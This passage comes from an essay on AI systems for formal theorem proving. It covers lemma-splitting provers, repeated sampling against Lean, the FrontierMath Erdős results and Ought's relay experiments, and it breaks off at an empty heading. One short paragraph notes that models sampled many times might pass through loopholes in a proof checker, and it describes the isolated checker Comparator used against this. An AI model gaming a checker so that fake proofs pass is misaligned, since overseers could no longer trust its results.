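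The word "important" made the forecast hard to satisfy. In 1958 one of Wang's programs generated about 14,000 formulas in an hour and stored about 1,000 that were theorems. Many were presumably new, in that nobody had bothered to write them down. Wang was disappointed because his tests for triviality were too crude to remove enough of the uninteresting ones.

A better candidate came in 1996, 28 years after the deadline, when William McCune's theorem prover EQP solved the Robbins problem. This is the question of whether three particular equations are enough to define a Boolean algebra (the algebra of "and", "or" and "not"), and it had been open since the 1930s. A newspaper report said that people would have called the proof creative if a human had thought of it, but Dean and Naibo classify it as brute-force search. EQP also had help dividing the problem. The mathematician Steve Winker had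 already shown that proving a simpler condition would be enough, and EQP's search proved that condition.

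## Current theorem provers that split a theorem into lemmas

Newer theorem provers get their subgoals from language models instead of from a mathematician or a hand-written table. One model writes a sketch, which is a formal proof with gaps, and further calls to the same model or another one fill the gaps.

*AXLE* (2026), which describes a set of tools for Lean, contains a small example. The claim is that the greatest common divisor of 2m + 1 and 2n + 1 always divides 2(m − n). The sketch has two gaps:

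1. The greatest common divisor divides (2m + 1) − (2n + 1).
2. (2m + 1) − (2n + 1) = 2(m − n).

The sketch's writer marks each gap with the word "sorry", and Lean checks everything else. Here it confirms that the two statements together imply the claim. A language model proved the first statement on its first attempt, and an automatic tool proved the second with a single command. Neither proof required any knowledge of the other.

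### How a recursive prover works

Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, describe a system that applies the same method again to any gap it can't fill. It combines a model trained to write Lean proofs (the prover) with a larger general-purpose model (the reasoner), usually Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given a theorem, it works roughly like this:

1. The prover writes four complete proofs. If Lean accepts one, the system stops.
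2. The reasoner looks up theorems that might help, writes an informal proof, and turns it into a sketch. It has up to four attempts and sees Lean's error messages.
3. The reasoner rewrites each gap as a separate lemma, with whatever assumptions and earlier claims the lemma needs. Lean checks that the lemmas would imply the theorem.
4. The prover tries each lemma four times.
5. If it fails, the reasoner judges whether the lemma is true and correctly stated. If not, the system returns to step 2 with a description of the fault.
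6. If the lemma looks right, the reasoner tries to write a short proof, usually of 30 lines or fewer.
7. If that fails too, the lemma goes back to step 2 as a theorem in its own right, up to five levels deep.

If any lemma remains unproved at the end, the system starts again with a new sketch. One successful sketch is enough to prove the theorem, but a sketch succeeds only if all its lemmas are proved. If each of five lemmas has an independent 80% chance of being provable, the sketch works only about one time in three. Computer scientists call this structure of alternative sketches and required lemmas an AND/OR graph. *LEVER* (2026) is a method for searching such graphs that takes cost into account.

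Lean can confirm that a sketch is valid, but not that it is useful. Davis (2025), in *Gödel's Poetry*, shows a sketch by GPT-5 for the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. It has five gaps:

1. For every n, there is a number P equal to the product of the primes up to n.
2. The same statement again.
3. P + 1 has a prime divisor q.
4. Any such q is greater than n.
5. For every n, there is a prime greater than n.

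The fifth gap is the theorem itself, so it implies the theorem and the sketch is still valid. A worker who also receives the other four statements can finish quickly, but one who receives only the fifth still has to solve the original problem. GPT-5 did come up with the question that Harth thought few people would ask, which is how to construct a new prime from a finite set of primes. But Euclid's proof is in so many textbooks that this is weak evidence of how GPT-5 would do on unfamiliar theorems.

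In Davis's system, GPT-5 gets six attempts to correct a faulty sketch. If they all fail, or if the gaps are nested more than 20 levels deep, the program returns to an earlier point in the tree and prompts GPT-5 for a different approach.

*MechMath* (2026) instead has a model write a complete Lean proof, then replaces the parts that Lean rejects with gaps. The gaps are wherever the model made mistakes, which may not be where a mathematician would divide the proof.

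### One theorem from sketch to finished proof

*Planning to Hammer* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2026) follows a theorem about graphs through its system, Quarry, which uses Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined to each other, and a node's degree is the number of neighbours it has. Suppose two different nodes, v and x, both have the largest degree in a graph, n, but are not neighbours. The theorem is that removing x leaves the largest degree at n.

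This is easy to see, because removing x can't raise any node's degree and v keeps all n of its neighbours. But the human-written formal proof has more than 25 steps. CoqHammer, a tool that passes a goal to older automatic provers, couldn't prove the theorem. GPT-5.2 wrote eight complete proofs with the right outline, but Rocq rejected all of them. Each relied on lemmas that don't exist, and seven made the same mistake about which kind of number a "≤" sign was comparing.

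Quarry found a proof as follows:

1. GPT-5.2 proposed up to eight sketches, each consisting of some lemmas and a proof of the theorem from them. The sketch that Quarry eventually used has four lemmas. The first is that removing a node never raises the largest degree. The second is that removing x doesn't change v's degree if they are not neighbours. The third is that the largest degree is at least the degree of any given node. The fourth describes v's neighbours after the removal in terms of its neighbours before.
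2. Rocq checked that the theorem follows if the lemmas are true. The first lemma shows that the new largest degree is at most n, and the second and third show that it is at least n. (The proof doesn't use the fourth.)
3. A formula estimated how hard each lemma would be, using features such as the length of the statement and the number of assumptions. The four scores were 0.12, 0.38, 0.51 and 0.34. A sketch gets the score of its hardest lemma, so this one scored 0.51 and beat an alternative that scored 0.89.
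4. CoqHammer proved the first lemma directly. The second needed one further lemma, about the size of a set, and the third needed two about the largest item in a list.
5. Quarry put the pieces together into a tree of 12 nodes, and Rocq accepted the result.

A worker on the third lemma has to know what "degree" and "largest degree" mean, but not that a node is being removed. The lemmas below it are about lists, and someone could choose them without seeing the theorem. This is very close to what factored cognition requires. The outline at the top came from a model that saw the whole theorem, but the outline was not the difficult part here, since GPT-5.2 got it right in all eight attempts.

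### Scores with and without splitting

Two common tests are miniF2F and PutnamBench. The miniF2F test set has 244 problems from school mathematics and competitions. As of September 2025, PutnamBench had 660 problems from the Putnam competition. The table gives results from Varambally and colleagues for a single prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, with different models as the reasoner.

| Who wrote the sketches | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
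|---|---|---|
| Nobody (4 complete attempts) | 74.6% | – |
| Nobody (many complete attempts) | 92.2% | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.7% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 70.0% |

Varambally and colleagues also varied how many levels deep the system could split a theorem. It solved 75% of miniF2F with no splitting, 98.4% with two levels and 98.7% with three. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of splitting, because the version without it made only four attempts per problem. The full system averaged 939 calls on each problem that it had to split, and it used 22.8 million tokens on the hardest problem (a token is a word or part of a word).

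A fairer comparison is with the same prover making 8,192 attempts at the complete proof, which left 19 miniF2F problems unsolved, whereas the full system left two. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone solved 49.1% after 16,384 attempts, so the combination was better than either model by itself. But with gpt-oss-120b, a weaker model from OpenAI, as the reasoner, splitting was no better than having the prover make many attempts. On PutnamBench, changing the reasoner raised the number of solved problems from 88 to 462. The reasoner also judges lemmas and writes short proofs, so we can't attribute the whole difference to better sketches.

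*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) used splitting mainly to produce training data. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters, wrote the sketches, and a 7-billion-parameter prover filled the gaps. The researchers collected hundreds of problems that the sketches clearly made easier for the small prover, which couldn't solve them whole but could prove every lemma. Together, the two models solved 90.2% of a second set of 244 miniF2F problems, but the researchers also used that set for training.

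They then trained a single model on the assembled proofs and DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, and rewarded it whenever Lean accepted a proof. This is similar to amplification followed by distillation. The model writes a whole proof in one go. It solved 88.9% of the miniF2F test problems, with 8,192 attempts at each, and 49 of 658 PutnamBench problems. During training, its proofs often departed from the planned lemmas. Ren and colleagues found that penalising this early in training made the model more accurate, especially on complex theorems.

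The experiments on Quarry best separate the effects of splitting. The table shows how many theorems each version proved with at most ten minutes per theorem. The first two sets each contain 100 theorems from existing Rocq projects. The third contains 58 problems about program correctness. Zhang and colleagues translated these problems from another language so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

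| Version | CoqGym100 | Wigderson100 | TransBench58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoqHammer alone | 19 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 writing whole proofs | 45 | 31 | 1 |
| Quarry without CoqHammer | 41 | 23 | 5 |
| Quarry with one sketch per goal | 38 | 35 | 4 |
| Quarry with eight unranked sketches | 51 | 49 | 7 |
| Quarry | 55 | 52 | 9 |

Zhang and colleagues justify splitting a theorem into lemmas with essentially the same formula that the previous section gives for known subgoals. In practice, splitting helped consistently only when Quarry could choose among several sketches and had a reliable tool for proving the small lemmas. Without CoqHammer, Quarry did worse on the first two sets than GPT-5.2 did by writing whole proofs.

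Most of the trees were also small. CoqHammer could prove 41 of Quarry's 116 theorems without splitting, and the other 75 took 200 lemmas, an average of fewer than three each. In the third set, the solved problems mostly needed one key fact that stays true while the program runs. Zhang and colleagues think the difficulty was more in finding this fact than in building a deep tree.

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, built a similar system for proving programs correct in Lean. It raised the success rate on a pilot set from 46.2% to 69.2% without changing the underlying model. It also solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks. These results are harder to interpret because the system added other kinds of help besides splitting. One component judges whether a line of work is making progress and stops it if not, which is part of what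 Schoenfeld called control. After weak early results on a larger project, Tan concluded that this judgement still had to improve.

*Gödel's Poetry* reports that its prover scores 90.4% on miniF2F without splitting theorems into lemmas. Davis writes that splitting improves this score significantly, but that nobody has fully measured the gain.

### Sketches that lead nowhere

Direct counts of useless sketches are rare. Quarry proved 77 theorems with one sketch per goal and 116 with eight, so the first sketch was often not good enough. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) reports that prompting a model to split theorems into subgoals had "consistently low success rates". For the much simpler task of differentiating a formula, *VERIFY-RL* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 21.6% of model-written subproblems were no easier than the original problem, didn't help to solve it, or weren't properly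 related to it.

The researchers describe several limits of splitting theorems into lemmas. Zhang and colleagues mention proofs that are one long chain of rewriting, with no natural place to split it. When all of Quarry's sketches for a goal fail for the same reason, Quarry can't use that information to write better ones. Davis expects GPT-5's sketches to be less helpful in specialised fields such as category theory, and warns that a deep tree may need hundreds of calls to an expensive model.

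Joining the lemmas can also be difficult. *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (2025) reports that the general-purpose models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much better at combining the lemmas into a final proof than the specialised prover that had proved them. The researchers had expected the specialised prover to be best. Whoever assembles the proof may therefore need to understand more than the workers who prove its parts.

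### What the lemma workers share

Most of these provers give their workers somewhat more information than a copy gets in basic HCH. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 lets a worker assume the lemmas that come earlier in the sketch without needing to see their proofs. Quarry keeps a list of proved lemmas and reuses one if it comes up again.

In *Seed-Prover* (2025), from ByteDance, the model writes some useful lemmas before it attempts the main proof. A shared pool stores each lemma with its proof, its difficulty and the lemmas it depends on. Later attempts can look up relevant lemmas, and one lemma's proof can suggest how to prove another. The pool serves as the shared notebook from the earlier search example. *DreamProver* (2026) extends the idea to libraries of lemmas that can be reused across theorems.

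Seed-Prover solved 331 of 657 PutnamBench problems in 2025, and Tan reports that its successor solved nearly 88%. Seed-Prover and another system, Aristotle, both reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *Aristotle* (2025), Seed-Prover writes a whole formal proof and revises it until Lean accepts it, while Aristotle builds a proof one step at a time, guided by a model that reasons informally. *Aristotle* adds that the lead on other tests has alternated between the two approaches.

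### Who writes the sketch

Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the same standard at that Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, which human judges marked. OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model. Finding proofs at this level therefore did not require an explicit tree of lemmas, though such a tree was very useful for writing formal proofs.

Varambally and colleagues cite an estimate, based on human marking, that reasoning models can solve about 83% of PutnamBench informally. The best publicly available provers had formally proved only 13%. Hilbert proves 70%, and its reasoner writes an informal proof of the whole theorem before it writes the sketch. So for many of these problems, the reasoner may have found the proof before Hilbert split the theorem into lemmas. The lemma workers would then be filling in details that Lean requires but a mathematician would leave out.

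These results are good evidence that a group can complete a formal proof once somebody has a good sketch, and weaker evidence that a group can find the idea behind it. The further splits are a partial exception, because when Hilbert or Quarry can't prove a lemma, it needs a new sketch for that lemma, which can be about something much narrower than the original theorem. In a deep tree, most of the planning could therefore happen far below the original theorem.

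Some systems also divide the work of making a single sketch into stages. Hilbert uses separate calls to search for theorems, select the relevant ones, write the informal proof and convert it into Lean. In *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), a model reviews the informal plan before it is turned into a sketch. For each step, the model judges whether there is a conclusion that Lean could check and how hard the step would be to write in Lean. But this model still receives the whole theorem and the whole plan. None of the systems described here splits one sketch among workers who each see only part of the theorem.

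*Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) also uses a single call to read the full problem and write all the lemmas. But its prompt lists strategies to use when the goal has certain visible features, much like the narrow heuristics that Schoenfeld thought students could learn. For example, the model should prove each part separately if the goal is "P and Q", and try induction if the goal concerns a recursive structure. A worker who knew little else could follow this advice, but it wouldn't lead anyone to Euclid's product of primes.

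An undivided call can be short. On problems that needed splitting, Hilbert's reasoner used an average of about 2.3 million tokens over 548 calls, or roughly 4,200 tokens per call. A person could read that much, about 3,000 words, in 15 minutes. Calls in which the reasoner writes a proof sketch may be longer than average, but a competition problem is short enough for one worker to read in full.

By that measure these provers come close to respecting the context limit, and their workers do choose the splits. But what each call contributes depends on everything the model learned in training, just as a chess network's choice of move does. When Varambally and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with gpt-oss-120b, their system solved 374 fewer PutnamBench problems, even though the procedure and the limits on each worker stayed the same. For this system at least, more calls to a weaker model didn't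 make up for the ability of a stronger one.

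## Sampling many candidate proofs against an exact checker

The simplest way to use a weak prover is to run it many times and keep any proof that Lean accepts. Each attempt starts from the full statement and runs independently, so nobody has to split the problem. Failed attempts waste only computing time, since Lean rejects them. If this worked well enough, a large group of short-lived workers could find proofs without anyone having to think of good subquestions.

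### How many attempts a proof takes

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the probability p that an attempt succeeds is 1 in 10,000, about 6,900 attempts give an even chance of success, and about 30,000 give a 95% chance. At ten cents an attempt, 30,000 attempts cost $3,000, which is cheap for an important theorem. But if p is one in a billion, a 95% chance of success costs about $300 million.

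An attempt's chance of success can easily be very small when a proof needs several ideas at once. Suppose a proof needs three independent ideas, and each attempt has a 1% chance of hitting on each. The chance of getting all three is 0.01³, so the first success takes about a million attempts on average. If a checker could confirm each idea separately, workers could find them one at a time, which would take about 100 attempts per idea, or 300 altogether.

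Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it is the one the proof needs. Suppose one attempt in ten produces a true lemma, and only one in a hundred produces the useful one. After 100 attempts, the workers have about ten true lemmas and don't know which to build on. If the second lemma depends on the first, and the third on both, they have to make 100 attempts from each of those ten, then 100 more from each of the hundred resulting pairs. The total is about 11,100 attempts, which is many more than 300 but still 90 times fewer than a million.

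### Where repetition stops helping

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts. In one experiment, a language model tried to fix real faults in software, and automatic tests decided whether each fix worked. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt, so the weaker model outperformed it when given enough attempts.

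If each attempt had had a 15.9% chance of fixing any given fault, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. The model failed on 44%, so its chance per attempt on most of those must have been around 1% or less. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Across a whole set of problems, the failure rate falls much more slowly, because the problems left unsolved are increasingly those with an extremely small chance of success per attempt.

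Repetition can't help if p is zero, and failures alone can't show whether p is zero or just very small. The prover behind Hilbert left 19 miniF2F problems unsolved after 8,192 attempts at each. For any one of these problems, 8,192 failures would be unlikely if p were above about 0.04%, but another 100,000 attempts might still have produced a proof.

Training can raise p without making new problems solvable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training that rewarded correct answers. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the originals solved more when both had enough attempts. On this account, training mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach. In *ProRL* (2025), however, researchers at Nvidia reported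 that a model trained for longer did better than the original even when both had many attempts, and that it solved some problems on which the original failed every time.

### FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof

Google DeepMind built three well-known systems that combine repeated attempts with a trained proposer. FunSearch (2023) looked for cap sets, among other things. In a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, three different points form a line if their coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line. In two dimensions the largest has four points, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points, far too many to try every subset.

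FunSearch looked for a short program that builds a large cap set:

1. A person writes a fixed program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line.
2. A language model sees some of the best priority functions so far and writes a new one.
3. The computer runs the program with the new function and counts the points in the resulting cap set.
4. Functions that score well go into the pool from which the model sees examples.

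A FunSearch run could take on the order of a million samples. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. The score also measured partial progress, since a function that reaches 480 points is a better starting point than one that reaches 450, even though neither sets a record.

AlphaEvolve (2025) applies the same method to whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 required. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about three-quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time. In an early 2026 interview with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the mathematician Daniel Litt described AlphaEvolve as automated search aided by a clever language model.

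AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, where no score measures how close an attempt came to succeeding. Its network suggests the next step and estimates how promising the partial proof is, much as AlphaZero's network does for moves and positions in chess. Lean rejects the step immediately if it is illegal and otherwise returns what remains to be proved. The network learned from millions of formal problems. For a very hard theorem, AlphaProof also generates many variants, such as special cases, and trains on them before retrying the original. Its attempts are then no longer independent, because training on the variants raises the chance of proving the theorem. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with up to three days of computing for some of them.

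### Sixty-eight open problems under a fixed budget

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures that, unlike Olympiad problems, had no known solution as of August 2026. The conjectures come from a catalogue, run by Thomas Bloom, of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human produced it. Each model made one attempt at every conjecture, with $300 of computing and up to 72 hours. To succeed, a model had to produce a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation.

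A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four models, including OpenAI's previous flagship and two recent Claude models, solved none. At that rate, a solution costs roughly $10,000, counting the failures. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom calculated its spending using another model's prices. As a result, Astra's failed attempts used nearly twice the intended budget.

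Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, many of them with larger budgets.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solved problems.

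Rare luck can't explain this pattern. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, but if its first success had been a one-in-a-thousand accident, it would almost certainly have failed the next time. It also wasn't repeating one memorised argument, since Adamczewski and Bloom counted, on a first look, three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126. Sampling better explains the results on problems 548 and 571, which a single attempt would probably have failed to solve.

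The 172 failures suggest that Astra's average chance of success on the other 56 problems was below about 2% per attempt, but they are too few to tell a 1% chance from none. Another 300 attempts at one of these problems would cost $90,000 or more, and would probably solve it if the chance was 1% but achieve nothing if it was zero. Adamczewski and Bloom would like someone to measure how the number of solutions grows with the budget and the number of attempts.

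Early in 2026, Litt expected then-current models to settle some mildly interesting conjectures if they could make a million attempts at each. He thought a model given more time would try more things but wouldn't have better ideas. By September, one model, Astra, was settling harder conjectures in a single attempt of 15 or 16 hours. Four other models had settled none on the same budget. The improvement came mainly from a better proposer, although each of Astra's attempts also contained many smaller trials that it could check in Lean.

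### What the checker established

The law of repeated attempts applies to cheating as well. If a loophole in the checker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning up per attempt, and a real proof has a one-in-a-million chance, nearly all the accepted proofs will be fake. Epoch therefore used a program called Comparator, which receives only the text of the finished proof. It runs the text in isolation, requires the theorem to be identical to a trusted copy, and replays every step through Lean's kernel. (Checkers that are themselves trained models are a harder case, which a later section covers.)

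Comparator can't confirm that the Lean statement expresses what Erdős meant. Before this test, Tsoukalas and colleagues had run a proof-search program on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine statements came from seven problems, and according to Adamczewski and Bloom, only four of the seven were unambiguously resolved. For another, the answer depended on what "density" meant.

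Exact checking can also require far more work than finding the argument. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in 18 pages of ordinary mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the Lean version came to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep result that the original proof could cite. A model may therefore have found correct arguments for some of the 68 problems and run out of money while formalising them.

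### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that they include solutions to, or significant progress on, hundreds of open problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service.

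If each family counts as one success, the success rate was about 9%. The three-hour figure covers only the results OpenAI released. If the failures took as long as the successes, each family took about 32 hours of computing, including the failures, and the failures may well have taken longer. OpenAI didn't say which problems the model failed to solve, so nobody can tell whether it mostly solved the easier ones.

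OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland recommends treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. By contrast, OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars.

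Lean had checked only part of the release. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports formal proofs for 127 problems, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share of main results formally checked at about 42%. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. Mathematicians still have to check the unformalised papers themselves.

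The release also solved many of the problems that Epoch had chosen. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October, counting all sources, and 51 were still open. A different model could therefore solve at least some of the 63 problems that Astra had failed to solve.

### Whether this is brute force

Dean and Naibo argued in 2024 that computers' successes on open problems relied on brute force, by which they meant some refinement of generating candidates and testing them, and that the results had low logical complexity. The results were Σ⁰₁ statements, which claim that there is a finite object that a mechanical test can recognise. An exhaustive search will eventually confirm any true statement of this kind.

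One of the three examples is FunSearch's cap set, since anyone can test 512 given points. Another is the Robbins problem. The third is about colouring whole numbers red or blue so that no a, b and c with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. In 2016 a satisfiability program showed that this becomes impossible once the numbers go up to 7,825. The search was enormous but involved only finitely many colourings.

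Problem 1 in Epoch's test is an exception to the pattern. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also has this property, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that there is a fixed c > 0 such that the largest number N in any such set of n numbers is at least c · 2^n. The best known construction had reached about 0.22 · 2^n. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for every ε > 0, some such set has N ≤ ε · 2^n.

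A search could find a suitable set for one value of ε, but no list of examples covers every value. Astra had to find a general construction, which uses a sequence of matrices whose determinants approach zero. Problem 548 isn't a Σ⁰₁ statement either. It makes a claim about every finite graph with enough edges, so searching through graphs could only have refuted it. Dean and Naibo's second observation was reasonable for the cases they examined, but it doesn't cover these problems.

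They could correctly answer that a formal proof is a finite object that Lean can recognise, so looking for one is always a search of the simple kind. But the same is true when a mathematician looks for one. Poincaré spent a fortnight at his table trying combinations and rejecting them. If all generating and testing is brute force, calling Astra's work brute force doesn't distinguish it from Poincaré's.

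Dean and Naibo's general argument about undecidability doesn't predict which questions will be solved. In 2024 they gave Navier–Stokes as an example of a substantial open problem. OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026, and mathematicians believe it is correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Mathematicians had been getting close to solving the problem themselves, and have so far learned very little from the 166-page manuscript.

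### A trained proposer as stored insight

*On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) considers a proof of ten steps with 100 choices at each, which gives 100^10, or 10^20, possible paths. A trained proposer that picks the right step half the time gets all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. Training has then reduced the search by a factor of about 10^17, and repeated sampling covers the remaining factor of 1,000. If the proposer picks the right step only one time in ten, the search takes ten billion attempts.

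Sampling replaces insight only when the proposer already has most of what the proof needs. Asvin calls a network's learned preferences "implicit concepts". They change the order in which the network tries the available moves, whereas an explicit concept provides a new kind of move. His example is whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Trying arrangements reveals very little, however cleverly one chooses them. But colouring the squares as on a normal chessboard shows that the two missing corners have the same colour. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work.

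Asvin thought that existing AI systems couldn't come up with something like the colouring while working on a single problem. The results of 2026 don't settle whether he was right. Astra proved a result about non-sofic groups, a kind of infinite group that finite ones can't approximate well. According to Scientific American, the key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. The magazine credits the model with superhuman patience rather than a profound leap. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

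Persistent search can't be the whole explanation. Epoch gave its agents a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, which make about 113 billion pairs. At one second per pair, checking them all would take about 3,600 years. Something in the model's training must have made the right pair much more likely to come up. For Poincaré, creation meant recognising a kinship between known facts. By that standard the step counts as insight, though much of it was already in the two papers and in what the model had learned about using them.

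Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones. They also note that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. In a passage they quote, Litt says of his own work that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". A model working on a single conjecture has to find its own lemmas, but someone else chose the conjecture.

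These results show that a proposer can find a proof without anyone dividing the problem for it, and that a mechanical check can confirm the proof. They don't show that workers under a context limit could have found it together. Epoch's agents worked for hours on each problem, using a model whose training took far longer. The software let them delegate parts of the work to other agents and keep notes in a persistent memory. In an earlier test on 492 conjectures about integer sequences, adding those features to a basic agent didn't change how many it solved.

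## Experiments that split problems among people or model calls

Harth gave two reasons for expecting short-lived workers to fail at discovery, however many of them there are. The first, which he called the alternating problem, is that hard thinking alternates between asking questions and answering them, and a worker with an hour can do this only a limited number of times. The second, the translation problem, is that workers have to put every insight into a message before anyone else can use it, and some of the insight gets lost.

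### A model of progress

To make the first reason precise, Harth treated a worker's progress on a problem as a number and asked how much one answered subquestion adds to it. If each answer added a fixed fraction of the problem's difficulty, hard problems would take no more questions than easy ones. But a student who has to write 1/(a + bi) in the form c + di has almost finished after asking how to make the denominator real, whereas no comparable question brings anyone close to settling an open conjecture about primes.

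Harth thought it more realistic that each answer adds a fraction c of the progress so far, because people who understand more ask better questions. Starting from one unit, progress after t questions is then

(1 + c)^t.

If c is 0.1 and a worker has time for 50 questions, she reaches about 117 units. A person who thinks alone for years gets only a thousandth as much from each question, because she has to answer it herself in a few seconds. She needs about 48,000 questions to reach 117 units, but after a million questions she reaches roughly 10^43. Harth says real progress is far more erratic, but in his model the worker's exponent stops at 50, while the exponent for the person thinking alone keeps growing.

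In HCH, a worker could also ask a copy which questions to ask. Harth doubted that this would help much, because good questions usually depend on the answers to earlier ones. Two early posts in his series were about subquestions that turned out to be bad, and he says he wouldn't have realised this without writing them.

The model leaves out what happens when one worker passes her progress to the next. Suppose her notes preserve a fraction s of it. Each shift then multiplies the group's progress by 117s, so the group keeps making progress as long as the notes preserve more than about 1%. But if reading the notes takes the whole shift, the next worker asks no questions and the group loses progress. The alternating problem is therefore serious only if the translation problem is also serious.

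Harth expected it to be serious for three reasons. Messages can't teach the skills that come from long practice. A helper may leave out a discovery that matters more than the question she was asked. And halfway through a problem, someone asking how to think about it has to include everything they've worked out so far, which makes the question take much longer to write and to read.

He ended by predicting, with 85% confidence, that Ought would not demonstrate anything like solving the hardest exercise in a textbook with a tree of people who are unfamiliar with the material and have at most 30 minutes each. The people could use pointers and consult the same helper repeatedly. Before writing the series, he would have put the probability at 50–60%.

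### Programming in ten-minute shifts

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay in which each player worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then left notes and code for someone who hadn't seen the problem. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short program.

One Project Euler problem is to find the smallest cube for which exactly five arrangements of its digits are cubes. For example, the digits of 345³ = 41,063,625 can be rearranged to give two other cubes, 384³ and 405³. The problem becomes easy once somebody thinks of sorting each cube's digits. All three cubes above then become 01234566, so a program only has to count matches. A player who inherits that idea could finish in ten minutes, but might not even get through the notes if they are several pages of failed attempts.

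Ought (2018) reports that 98 people signed up and solved four of 40 problems in 281 attempts. The success rate was low, but the players spent only about 47 hours in total, or 70 minutes per problem. Fifteen of the problems had fewer than five attempts, so it is unknown whether longer chains of players would have solved them. Some players couldn't have solved the problems even working alone, and players who didn't know each other had trouble trusting inherited code, which sometimes did contain bugs.

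*Solving math problems by relay*, a later account of the experiment, concludes that the relay was less efficient than having one person work alone. In the discussion below it, a player recalls opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing all ten minutes just to read the problem and what others had tried. Players got further when a predecessor had left a self-contained task. On one problem about primes, someone had worked out that the solution needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, and a newcomer could write one without understanding the rest. But finding a bug often required understanding both the problem and the code.

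The organiser thought the results showed little about factored cognition, since the groups might have struggled because of the problems, the mix of players or the software. That seems right about the success rate, but the player's account is more informative because it describes how the translation problem arose, although it is one person's memory. It also suggests a partial remedy, since players found it useful to spend some of their shift simplifying the notes. A commenter proposed having one player in every few do only that, but Ought doesn't report testing the idea.

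### Reading tests in 90 seconds

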